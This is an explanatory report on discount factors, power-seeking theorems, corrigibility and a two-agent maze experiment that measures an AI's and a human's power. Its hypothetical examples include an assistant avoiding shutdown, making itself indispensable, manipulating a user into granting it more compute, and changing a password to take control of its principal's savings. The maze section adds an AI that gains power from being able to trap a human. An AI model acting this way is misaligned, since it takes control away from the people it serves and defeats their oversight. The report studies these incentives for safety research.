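# Discount rate and the trade-off between an AI agent's power and its principal's power

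## Discount factors, planning horizons and two kinds of power

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight an agent gives to later outcomes compared with earlier ones. The term is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. The discount factor also matters for who stays in control when an AI agent, called the assistant, acts for a person or group, called its principal.

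Suppose an assistant holds its principal's savings. It can spend the money now on something that can't be returned or resold, leave it in an account the principal can draw on at any time, or move it to an account that only the assistant can operate. The purchase rules out everything else the money could have bought. Leaving the money where the principal can reach it keeps all of the principal's options open. Moving it preserves the full sum, but the principal can then use it only through the assistant. Which option the assistant ranks highest depends partly on its discount factor.

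### How an agent weighs later outcomes

The usual model of such a choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the savings case, a state records how much money there is, what the principal already owns and who can operate the accounts. The actions are buying, holding and transferring. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state, and they depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward.

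That total usually contains a discount factor, written γ (gamma). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from a given moment as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so a reward t steps away has a weight of γ to the power t. A reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.005 at γ = 0.9 and 0.605 at γ = 0.99, more than a hundred times as much. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic and considers only the immediate reward.

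Discounting keeps the total reward finite when an interaction never ends. It also gives an agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. In the overview's example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough count of the steps that still matter to an agent with discount factor γ. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a factor near 1 is far-sighted, or patient. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, call the formula a rule of thumb. It is a loose one, since at either factor a little over a third of the total discount weight lies beyond the effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter version, the number of steps that includes all but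 a chosen fraction of the weight. With the fraction set at 5 per cent, this gives 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose the irreversible purchase is worth 20 to the principal now, while money left in the account will pay for something worth 30 ten steps later (an illustration, not taken from a source). At γ = 0.9, the later benefit is discounted to 10.5, so the assistant buys now. With the same principal and prices but γ = 0.99, the later benefit is discounted only to 27.1, so the assistant saves the money.

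Raising the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's choice and later reverse it back, so that example does not establish a general law. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two small problems in which an agent goes left or right and only γ varies. In the first, the agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above. In the second, going right gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². This value peaks at γ = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends, so the agent goes right at intermediate factors but left at very low and very high ones. When γ is very low, the agent gives little weight to the gain of 50, and when γ is very high, the later loss almost cancels that gain.

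### Steps, clocks and cut-offs

The discount factor γ applies per step, and a step can last any length of time. In the 2024 overview's example, an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 has a planning horizon of about two seconds. Tallec and colleagues consider an agent that takes 50 actions a second instead of 10. With the same γ, its horizon covers the same number of steps but only a fifth of the time. They propose raising γ to the power of the step's length, which moves it closer to 1 as steps get shorter.

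If the savings assistant makes one decision a day, γ = 0.99 gives it an effective horizon of 100 days (own illustration). If it makes one an hour, the horizon falls to about four days, and the designers would need roughly γ = 0.9996 to restore the 100 days. Readers can therefore learn little about an agent's patience from its discount factor unless they also know the length of a step.

Some agents instead have a fixed planning horizon, adding up rewards as far as some step m and ignoring everything afterwards. With a 50-step horizon and no discounting, step 50 has a weight of 1 and step 51 a weight of 0. At γ = 0.99 the weights are 0.605 and 0.599. An assistant whose plan stops at the end of December has no reason of its own to leave anything in the account for January, whereas a discounting assistant always has some reason, though perhaps a faint one. The cut-off can also move, so that the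 agent always looks the same number of steps ahead. Neither kind of cut-off removes the underlying difficulty that, for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one (*General Discounting versus Average Reward*).

### Four time quantities

"How far ahead does this assistant look?" could be a question about any of four quantities, and they need not agree.

The γ in the formulas above is the discount factor in the agent's own objective. *POMRL* (2022) further distinguishes the factor an agent plans with from the factor its designers use to evaluate the result. An agent with little data has a poor model of the world, which makes its long plans unreliable, so it may do better by the designers' far-sighted standard if it plans with a smaller factor. The best planning factor rises as data accumulate. A short planning horizon therefore doesn't prove that anyone intended the agent to neglect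 the future.

Measuring the principal's power introduces a separate discount factor. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have proposed AI systems whose objective is human power. Their *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives the AI system one factor for weighing people's power at later times and gives the people another for the delay before they attain a goal. Their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also keeps the two factors separate. In the 2026 paper, a goal that a person is certain to reach in exactly ten steps counts for 0.35 if the human factor is 0.9 and for 0.90 if it is 0.99, so changing this factor can make the same person in the same situation look much more powerful.

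A single γ may not describe the principal's actual preferences. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), measurements of people and animals do not fit exponential discounting at one fixed rate and often fit a hyperbolic curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose a hyperbolic and an exponential discounter both halve the value of a reward ten days away (own illustration). The exponential discounter then gives a reward fifty days away a weight of 0.03, and the hyperbolic one gives it 0.17. An agent that discounts exponentially also sticks to its plan, because the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they approach, whereas under other curves the passing of time alone can change the plan.

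Lastly, there is the length of the task or of the training episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end. If the length is fixed and known, designers can set γ to 1, and the agent then gives full weight to the last step and none to anything later. People confuse episode length with discounting because a discount factor is mathematically equivalent to a constant chance of 1−γ that the interaction ends at the next step. At γ = 0.99, that is a 1 per cent chance per step, or 100 steps on average. But a constant risk of ending and a known deadline create different incentives, and neither is determined by how long a particular job takes. An assistant may finish each payment in a minute and still give weight to who controls the account next year if its objective extends past the payment.

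### Power, for the agent and for the principal

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. Their formal measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

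The informal definition fits both parties. The assistant's power is the range of goals it could achieve from its present position, whatever its actual goal is. The principal's power is the range of goals the principal could achieve, which depends on how the assistant will behave. If only the assistant can operate the account that holds the savings, the principal can still buy almost anything, but only as long as the assistant keeps paying out on request.

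An assistant keeps its principal's options open if the principal can still reach many different outcomes after it acts. If it commits irreversibly to one outcome, it closes off others, but this does not always reduce the principal's power overall. For example, a principal who puts half their savings into a professional qualification can no longer buy a car with that money, but may have a far wider choice of jobs in three years.

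An AI assistant and the principal it serves can gain power together. Software that compares prices across every bank can help the assistant pursue more goals and the principal get more for the same money. But if control depends on a single password and the assistant changes it, the assistant gains exactly the power the principal loses. Many real cases involve both effects, such as a system that makes everyone's payments faster but that only the assistant knows how to operate.

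### Deference

Deference means leaving the principal able to instruct, correct or stop the agent, and complying when the principal does so. The nearest research term is corrigibility. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote an informal definition from Soares and colleagues (2015). A corrigible agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it creates.

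Carey and Everitt define obedience as shutting down with certainty whenever the human requests it, but an obedient agent can still escape control. Their running example, a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it, could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop. They therefore also require vigilance, which means the agent must ensure that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would do worse, in expectation, than stopping. An agent that meets both requirements can still make itself indispensable. If the savings assistant ties up the money in contracts that collapse without it, a well-informed principal may rightly decide not to switch it off. Carey and Everitt therefore add a third requirement, caution, under which shutting the agent down must not leave the human below a neutral level of expected benefit.

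An agent that meets all three requirements can still increase its own power. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating its user into granting it more computing power. The user is better off overall, so has no need to request shutdown.

Deference also does not guarantee that the principal keeps any options. If the principal orders the assistant to put all the savings into the non-refundable purchase, an obedient assistant does it, and the options are gone. An assistant that refuses protects the options but fails to defer. The refusal can be defended because the principal may regret the purchase, but options are of little use to people whose assistant will not let them use any. A designer who rewards an assistant for preserving its principal's power may therefore want it to refuse an order that a designer who rewards deference would want it to obey.

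### Three questions

With these distinctions in place, the relation between an assistant's patience and its principal's power divides into three questions.

1. Does a higher discount factor lead an assistant to preserve its principal's options or to spend them? The savings assistant might hold the money for later needs, or might sink it into something that pays off only over decades.
2. Does patience raise the assistant's incentive to gather power for itself faster than its incentive to defer? A far-sighted assistant has more future in which to use a password, and also more future in which to benefit from its principal's corrections.
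3. What happens when the two parties discount differently? The principal may want the money this summer while the assistant plans for the next thirty years, or the other way round.

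## What the power-seeking theorems say about the discount factor

Turner and colleagues take an MDP without its reward function and ask which actions would be optimal for most of the reward functions it could have. Some of their results hold at every discount factor, and others hold only for an agent that does not discount at all. The results therefore bear directly on whether patience makes an agent value keeping its options open, but much less on whether patience makes it less deferential, because the model contains one agent and no principal.

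### Two branches and a dead end

The running example is a small map. From the starting state, the agent can move left, move right or enter a dead end that it can never leave. The left and right branches each have an entry state that leads to a pair of states. In the left pair, the agent can stay in the first state as long as it likes, but if it moves to the second, it must return immediately. In the right pair, it can stay in either state. An agent in the first state of the right pair ("the right state" below) can therefore do everything that an agent in the first state of the left pair ("the left state") can do, and it can also stay in the second state of its pair.

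POWER puts a number on this difference. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could expect to collect from s if R were its goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The remaining rewards begin one step later, so they share a factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. Multiplying by 1−γ then turns the total into a weighted average, since the weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1−γ). An agent that is sure of a reward of 1 at every later step therefore scores 1 at any discount factor.

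Without this correction, every state would seem to grow more powerful as γ rose. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the average total discounted reward in the dead end is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, although the agent can do nothing there.

Turner and colleagues work out POWER for rewards of this kind, independent from one state to the next:

- **Dead end.** The agent receives the same reward for ever, and that reward averages 1/2. POWER is 1/2.
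- **Right state.** The agent picks the better of two states and stays there. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.
- **Left state.** The agent can have the better of two rewards at the next step. At the step after that it is in the left state again, whether it stayed or came back, and the reward there averages 1/2. The two averages alternate from then on, which gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

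The table gives the values at several discount factors (own calculation from these formulas; the rows for 0 and 1 are limits).

| γ | Dead end | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

At γ = 0 only the next step counts, and both pairs give the agent two options for that step, so the left and right states tie. As γ rises, it matters more that the agent cannot stay in the second state on the left, and the left state's POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.583. The gap between the right state and the dead end is 1/6 at every γ. A higher γ does not raise the POWER of any of the three states, but it gives more weight to lasting differences between positions and less to brief ones.

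The normalisation obscures one effect of patience. Without it, the right state's average discounted reward exceeds the dead end's by 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and by 16.5 at γ = 0.99 (own calculation). A more patient agent would therefore give up far more immediate reward to reach the right state, even though neither state's POWER score changes.

### Counting reward functions

The theorems concern "most" reward functions, and the proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to both states of the left pair and 0 to everything else. The left state is then worth 1/(1−γ) and the right state is worth 0. Swapping the two pairs' rewards also swaps these values.

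Turner and colleagues show that this swap turns each reward function that makes the left state more valuable into a different one that makes the right state more valuable, and no two are turned into the same function. The swap doesn't always work in the other direction. For example, suppose the second state of each pair has a reward of 1. The agent can stay in that state on the right but can visit it only every other step on the left, so the right state is worth more. The swap leaves this reward function unchanged, so it doesn't produce one that favors the left state. The right state is therefore more valuable under at least as many of the counted reward functions as the left state, and sometimes under more.

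The count is taken within each orbit, which here means the set of reward functions produced by shuffling one list of rewards among the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because it allows ties. For example, a reward of 1 on a single state favours stepping left in three placements and right in three (own illustration). The count also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although the paper acknowledges that designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

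### Which results need γ = 1

Two of the paper's results hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1. Proposition 6.6 shows that if the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of those from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Proposition 6.9 makes the same comparison between actions, and also shows that the action with more futures tends to be optimal as well as POWER-seeking. It requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after taking the more restrictive action, and that no third action leads to the same places. Stepping right and stepping left meet these conditions. In the paper's example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it, optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because that strictly reduces the available options.

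In such situations, impatient agents also tend to keep their options open. The count favours the right branch at γ = 0.1 as well as at γ = 0.99. The preference can disappear at γ = 0, because the agent then looks only at the next state. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is as likely to prefer left as right.

Proposition 6.9 does not cover the dead end because it requires the copied futures to match in timing. The agent can settle in the dead end after one step but needs two to settle in either branch, and an impatient agent may care about the difference. At γ = 0, the dead end and the two branches are each the best choice for a third of reward functions (own calculation, again for independent, identically distributed rewards).

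The results on shutdown apply when γ = 1. At this limit, an agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so temporary rewards and extra steps along the way don't affect the average. The average depends only on how the agent divides its time among states once it has settled into a long-run pattern. Proposition 6.12 shows that states from which the agent can reach more of these patterns tend to have more POWER. Theorem 6.13 shows that optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of patterns. Corollary 6.14 concludes that they therefore tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent would stay forever.

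That last result has a stronger consequence for shutdown than for ordinary resting places. A robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room may still pass through it. But designers often represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must have avoided shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, a ghost can end the game at once, while other moves lead to thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal at γ = 1 to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

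Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later made the count more precise. The small map has four states in which an agent can stay for ever, including the dead end. At γ = 1, at least three-quarters of every orbit favours avoiding the dead end, compared with two-thirds at γ = 0. Patience therefore raises the share of goals that favour survival, though only modestly in so small an environment.

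A practical agent might have a discount factor just below 1, such as 0.99. POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action gains strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so at every γ close enough to 1. Turner (2022) also proves in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that as γ increases, the ranking of states by POWER stops changing at some value below 1.

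Neither result specifies how close γ must be to 1, because this depends on the environment. Suppose the right state lies at the end of a 20-step corridor with no branches (own illustration, using a formula from the thesis). The entrance to the corridor then has a POWER of 1/2 + γ²⁰/6. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.520, less than the left state's 0.588. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.636, more than the left state's 0.584. The entrance's POWER overtakes the left state's at about γ = 0.967, or at about γ = 0.9965 if the corridor has 200 steps.

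The continuity result also applies only to POWER. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether actions that are optimal for most reward functions at γ = 1 are still optimal for most when γ is slightly below 1. The proof that most goals favour avoiding shutdown therefore does not automatically carry over to an agent with γ = 0.99.

### Which moves gain POWER

The move that gains an agent the most POWER from a given state can depend on the discount factor γ. In one of Turner's examples, the agent can go up, go down or stay where it is. When γ is near 0, going down gains the most, because it leads to the state with the most immediate choices. When γ is near 1, going up gains more than going down, but staying put gains at least as much as either. Turner proves that staying put, when possible, is always among the most POWER-seeking actions at γ = 1. An agent that stays can still reach later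 any state it could have reached by moving now, and the delay does not reduce the value of reaching it. At this limit, no move can be expected to increase the agent's POWER.

A very patient agent gains little POWER from moves it can quickly reverse. If an agent can get from every state to every other, all states have equal POWER at γ = 1. If it can move between two states in a single step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A very patient savings assistant would gain almost no POWER by moving money into an account from which it could always move the money back, but losing access to the accounts for good could greatly reduce its POWER (own illustration). Patience therefore directs POWER-seeking towards irreversible changes, including a principal's decision to shut the assistant out.

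The share of goals that favour a particular path can also change with γ. Another example in the thesis has three paths and uniformly distributed rewards, and the first path is optimal for (3−γ)/6 of reward functions. This share falls from a half at γ = 0 to a third at γ = 1, while the share for each of the other two paths rises from a quarter to a third.

The optimal action can also lead to a state with less POWER. At γ = 0.12, with rewards that are more often high than low, Turner finds a case in which the path through the less powerful state is optimal with a probability of about 0.91. This can happen even when the agent is fully patient. In an example from Turner and colleagues at γ = 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Three long-run outcomes can be reached by going north, and only two of those three by going north-east.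 North-east is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because going north is a detour for an agent whose best outcome is one of the two that both routes can reach.

An agent can also gain POWER at one state and give it up at the next, much as people earn money to spend it. The theorems therefore only partly settle whether patient agents keep their options or use them up. Many goals make it worth keeping options open for a time, but these are the agent's own options, and it keeps them until it can use them for its goal.

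### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument does not require agents to act optimally, which almost no real system does. They call a decision procedure retargetable if, whenever one setting of its parameters leads to a given set of outcomes, some shuffle of that setting leads to a different set instead. Their simplified Pac-Man has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that chooses the highest value survives in four of the six, and so does an agent that chooses the lowest. The same tendency holds for agents that merely favour higher values, and for agents that accept anything above a threshold. If, for every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes, n distinct shuffles lead to the larger set instead, then at least n times as many settings lead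 to the larger set as to the smaller one.

Some agents fall outside the result. A program that always does the same thing is not retargetable, and a weak learner may not be either. The algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rewards for items in other rooms cannot affect what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Their generalisation extends the result to more kinds of agent, but not to more discount factors. γ does not appear in the general theorem, and the three-quarters figure for the dead end is again a result for γ = 1.

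The most damaging objection to treating these counts as predictions is that capable reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a policy best understood as optimising its reward. Turner himself is one of the objection's proponents, as Turner and Tadepalli report. Rewards change the network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. If he is right, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is a poor guide to the share of trained agents that would avoid it.

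Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that it has learned one of them. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so. This answers the objection for agents that learn such a goal in training. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the proof replaces the idealisation of optimal behaviour with another idealisation, a goal compatible with training. It treats as an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

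Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal argument establishes a version of this thesis strong enough to show that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that the existing theorems assume an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards. An agent whose goals do not have that form may have no single discount factor γ to raise or lower.

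### Why the theorems cannot compare power-seeking with deference

The theorems do not show that patience strengthens an agent's incentive to gather power more than it strengthens the incentive to defer. The first reason is that they include only one agent, and everyone else is part of the environment. A principal who might switch the assistant off appears only as a chance that certain actions lead to the dead end, with no goals or power.

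Suppose the right branch of the map stands for an account that the savings assistant can operate, and the dead end for losing access to it (own illustration). In one version, the principal can also use the account but never does. In the other, the assistant has changed the password, so the principal has lost control of the money. The assistant faces the same map in both versions and has the same POWER, 2/3 with access and 1/2 without. The formula does not measure the principal's loss of control.

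Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They present this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. They also cite earlier experiments in which programs that minimised a human player's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of influence over later states, behaved as adversaries, while programs that maximised it were helpful. Those programs directly targeted the human's empowerment, so the experiments do not show what happens when an agent pursues POWER for itself.

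The theorems also count goals without measuring how strongly an agent would act on them. A reward function that favours survival only slightly counts as much as one under which shutdown would be disastrous. The claim about patience compares two motives and how fast each grows, which requires measuring their strength.

Plain discounted reward is one possible measure, and it shows why timing matters. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the right state's average advantage over the dead end grows elevenfold, from 1.5 to 16.5. If a principal's correction would raise the assistant's reward by 1/6 at every later step, the value of accepting it also grows elevenfold (own illustration), so raising γ alone doesn't change the balance between control and deference. If the correction takes ten further steps to start raising reward, its value grows about 29-fold, and a higher γ favours deference. The effect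 reverses if control takes longer than correction to raise reward.

Proving the claim would require a model in which the assistant and the principal both act, with a rule for how the principal responds. It would also require a measure of the principal's power whose discount factor stays fixed while the assistant's changes. The assistant would need the option to defer, with both benefits and drawbacks. Let C(γ) be the most reward the assistant would give up to gain control, and D(γ) the most it would give up to remain correctable (this report's notation). The theorem would have to prove that C(γ)/D(γ) rises with γ and identify the environments and goals for which this holds, since the effect of γ in the timing example can go in either direction. The maze experiment in the next section provides part of such a model by measuring a human's POWER alongside an AI's, and the shutdown-button problem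 after it shows how much reward an assistant would give up for control.

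## A human and an AI in a maze: their measured power at short and long horizons

The power-seeking theorems treat the principal as part of the environment. In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo added a second agent to the model and computed both agents' POWER on small grids. They wanted to know whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default, and they published the work as a series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*. In their maze, greater patience did not put the two agents more at odds overall, but it gave the AI a new way to gain at the human's expense.

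### Measuring two agents at once

The two agents, "the human" and "the AI", each occupy a cell of a grid. At each step, they move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. They choose at the same time, and each knows where the other is. A state is a pair of positions, so a 3×3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states. Each agent has its own reward for every state, a random number between 0 and 1. Because the state includes both positions, all the rewards within the human's reach change when the AI moves, even if the human stays put.

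POWER assumes that an agent acts optimally, but with two agents the best policy for each depends on what the other does. One could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither agent gains by departing alone, but there may be several of these, and POWER would then have no single value. Harris and Suo avoid the problem by letting the agents learn one after the other:

1. The human learns the best policy for its own rewards while the AI moves at random. At this stage the AI stands for a machine that nobody has built yet, so the human treats it as part of nature.
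2. The researchers freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own rewards against it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to it to stand still.
3. The researchers work out how much discounted reward each agent collects from every state when both follow these policies, and average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

The two measures are

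POWER_H(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over pairs (R_H, R_A), of [V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over pairs (R_H, R_A), of [V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s)].

R_H and R_A are the human's and the AI's reward functions. V_A is the highest discounted reward the AI can expect from state s against a human whose policy is fixed. V_H is the reward the human's old policy gets from s once the AI has learned, though the human could often do better if allowed to learn again. The human's POWER therefore measures what a person can still achieve, using habits formed before the AI arrived, in a world that this faster learner now dominates.

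In a small example (own illustration), each agent chooses between two cells, and γ is so close to 0 that only the next step counts. If the AI is stuck in one cell, the human picks the better of two rewards. If the AI is free to move, the human can't tell where the AI will be and picks the cell whose two possible rewards have the higher average. The AI knows the human's policy and chooses its own cell accordingly.

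| Goals | AI | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Stuck | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Identical | Free | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Unrelated | Stuck | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Unrelated | Free | 0.617 | 0.667 |

The AI's freedom helps the human if they have the same goals and lowers the human's power by 0.050 if their goals are unrelated. The AI does not need to work against the human to cause this loss. An AI that moved at random would cause the same loss, because it comes from the human not knowing which pair of positions will result.

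### Nine cells, with shared and unrelated goals

The 3×3 grid shows the same pattern. If both agents always have the same reward function, the human's POWER is highest when both are in the centre, the cell with the most exits. The human benefits more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. Its POWER is 0.9206 when the AI is in the centre and the human in a corner, and 0.9139 when their positions are swapped. The AI can probably make better use of a central position because it learns last and knows the human's policy. The two agents' POWERs are necessarily equal in every state, because both receive the same reward at the same time.

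If the two reward functions are independent, the human's POWER is highest when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The more options the AI has, the less POWER the human has. The AI's POWER depends on its own position but hardly on the human's, apparently because the AI can exploit the human's fixed, predictable policy almost equally well from anywhere.

Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The agents' final goals are unrelated, but states that are good for one agent's prospects tend to be bad for the other's.

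The researchers then mixed the two cases to find out how much the agents' rewards had to agree before their POWER was no longer negatively correlated. They gave both agents the same reward function with some probability, and independent ones otherwise. This probability equals the correlation between the agents' rewards. As it rose from 0 to 1, the POWER correlation rose from about −0.5 to 1, crossing zero at a reward correlation of about 0.2.

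That figure depends on how the goals were mixed. It describes an AI that shares the human's goals completely one time in five and otherwise has unrelated goals, which is different from an AI that always shares them a little. A correlation between rewards is also a poor guide to whether an AI is safe. The AI's highest rewards could coincide with the human's lowest even if their rewards agreed almost everywhere else, and an AI that optimised its own rewards would seek those states. The experiment also did not vary the discount factor along with the goals, so it does not show whether patient agents need more agreement than impatient ones.

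### The maze at two discount factors

Harris and Suo compared planning horizons on a 7×7 grid with walls. The grid has 31 open cells, which gives 961 states if both agents can occupy the same cell. The agents' goals were independent in every run. Both agents had the same discount factor, either 0.1, which gives an effective horizon of just over one step, or 0.99. They ran each version with and without a rule against sharing a cell. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all states.

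| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can pass through each other | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

In Harris's single-agent experiments, an agent in this maze has the most POWER at junctions when γ = 0.1, since it has the most immediate choices there, and near the centre of the maze when γ = 0.99. The same places matter when two agents share the maze and can pass through each other. The short-sighted human (γ = 0.1) has the most POWER when it is at a junction and the AI is in a dead end. The far-sighted human (γ = 0.99) has the most when it is near the centre and the AI is further out. At both discount factors, the AI has more POWER in the better-placed cells, and its POWER depends little on where the human is.

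The agents cannot touch each other, but they have opposed interests because each agent's rewards depend on both positions. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other's prospects by moving, and the correlation in the top row would be exactly zero at every discount factor (own deduction). The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore reflect a conflict in which each agent keeps changing a situation that the other cares about, like people who share an office thermostat.

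### Avoiding each other, and blocking the corridor

If the agents cannot share a cell, each becomes an obstacle to the other. The maze then has 930 states, because the second agent can be in any of the 30 cells the first does not occupy.

For short-sighted agents, this rule reduces the opposition from −0.54 to −0.45. Harris compares two states in which the human is in the same place but the AI stands either at a junction or in a corridor cell right beside the human. Without the rule, the human has more POWER when the AI is in the corridor, because the AI has fewer options there. With the rule, the human has more POWER when the AI is at the junction, because in the corridor it blocks one of the human's few moves. Being next to the human also lowers the AI's POWER, so both agents do better at a distance from each other. This shared interest partly offsets their competition for junctions.

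For far-sighted agents the rule has the opposite effect, changing the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and the AI can trap the human inside by standing at the entrance. The AI's POWER is highest when it is two steps from being able to block the corridor and the human is in one of the two cells where the AI could trap it. In those states the human's POWER is much lower than in comparable ones.

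The AI has no goal of harming the human, so trapping the human must be valuable to it for another reason. The reward structure suggests one, though the experiment does not test this explanation. The AI's rewards depend partly on where the human is. If the AI can hold the human in the corridor, it can maintain a pair of positions that the human's policy would otherwise have changed, which gives the AI more outcomes to choose from.

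To trap the human by keeping the corridor closed, the AI has to stand at the entrance and give up its own freedom of movement. In reply to a reader who had asked about negotiators who deliberately limit their own choices, Harris pointed out that the AI has more POWER in this maze when it preserves its own options than when it actually restricts the human's. The AI values being able to restrict the human's options, so keeping its own options open includes keeping the option to take away the human's. An observer who watched only for blocked corridors might miss this, since the AI gains the POWER before it blocks anything and may never block anything under many goals.

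While trying out different discount factors, Harris and Suo noticed that signs of corridor blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. Below that, the blocking positions did not visibly increase the AI's POWER. The observation is anecdotal, and they did not publish the data. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to an effective horizon of ten steps, and some cells in this maze are at least ten steps apart. In a larger maze, the change would presumably come at a factor closer to 1, as with the long corridor in the single-agent calculation above. The observation is a reason to test AI systems at several horizons, since a test at γ = 0.9 could have missed behaviour that was plain at 0.99, but it does not show that 0.9 is a safe limit elsewhere.

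### What patience did to the opposition

Harris reports that the no-overlap rule in the maze reduced misalignment for short-sighted agents and worsened it for far-sighted ones. The table supports this, although far-sighted agents were no more opposed than short-sighted ones in either condition. Without the rule, when agents could pass through each other, raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99 weakened the negative correlation from −0.54 to −0.32. With the rule, the correlation was −0.45 at both discount factors.

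Patience changed what the agents competed for. When contact was possible, the short-sighted agents competed for junctions and tried to avoid each other, while the far-sighted ones competed for central cells and the AI also gained from controlling the corridor. Both patterns produced the same figure to two decimal places, probably by accident of this maze's layout. In a maze with several dead-end corridors, the far-sighted agents might be more opposed than the short-sighted ones, while in an open room the AI could never trap the human.

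The overall correlation in the two-agent maze does not support Harris's earlier suggestion that far-sighted agents might compete more. In the single-agent experiments, POWER became concentrated in fewer cells as the planning horizon grew, and Harris suggested that agents might therefore compete for those cells, but added that it was hard to draw firm conclusions from experiments with one agent.

### Why a correlation does not show how much power changes hands

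The correlation measures whether, across all states, the human tends to have less POWER where the AI has more, but not the size of the differences. In the two-cell example with unrelated goals, freeing the AI raises its POWER by 0.167 and lowers the human's by 0.050. The correlation across those two states is −1, and it would still be −1 if the human had lost 0.5 or 0.0005.

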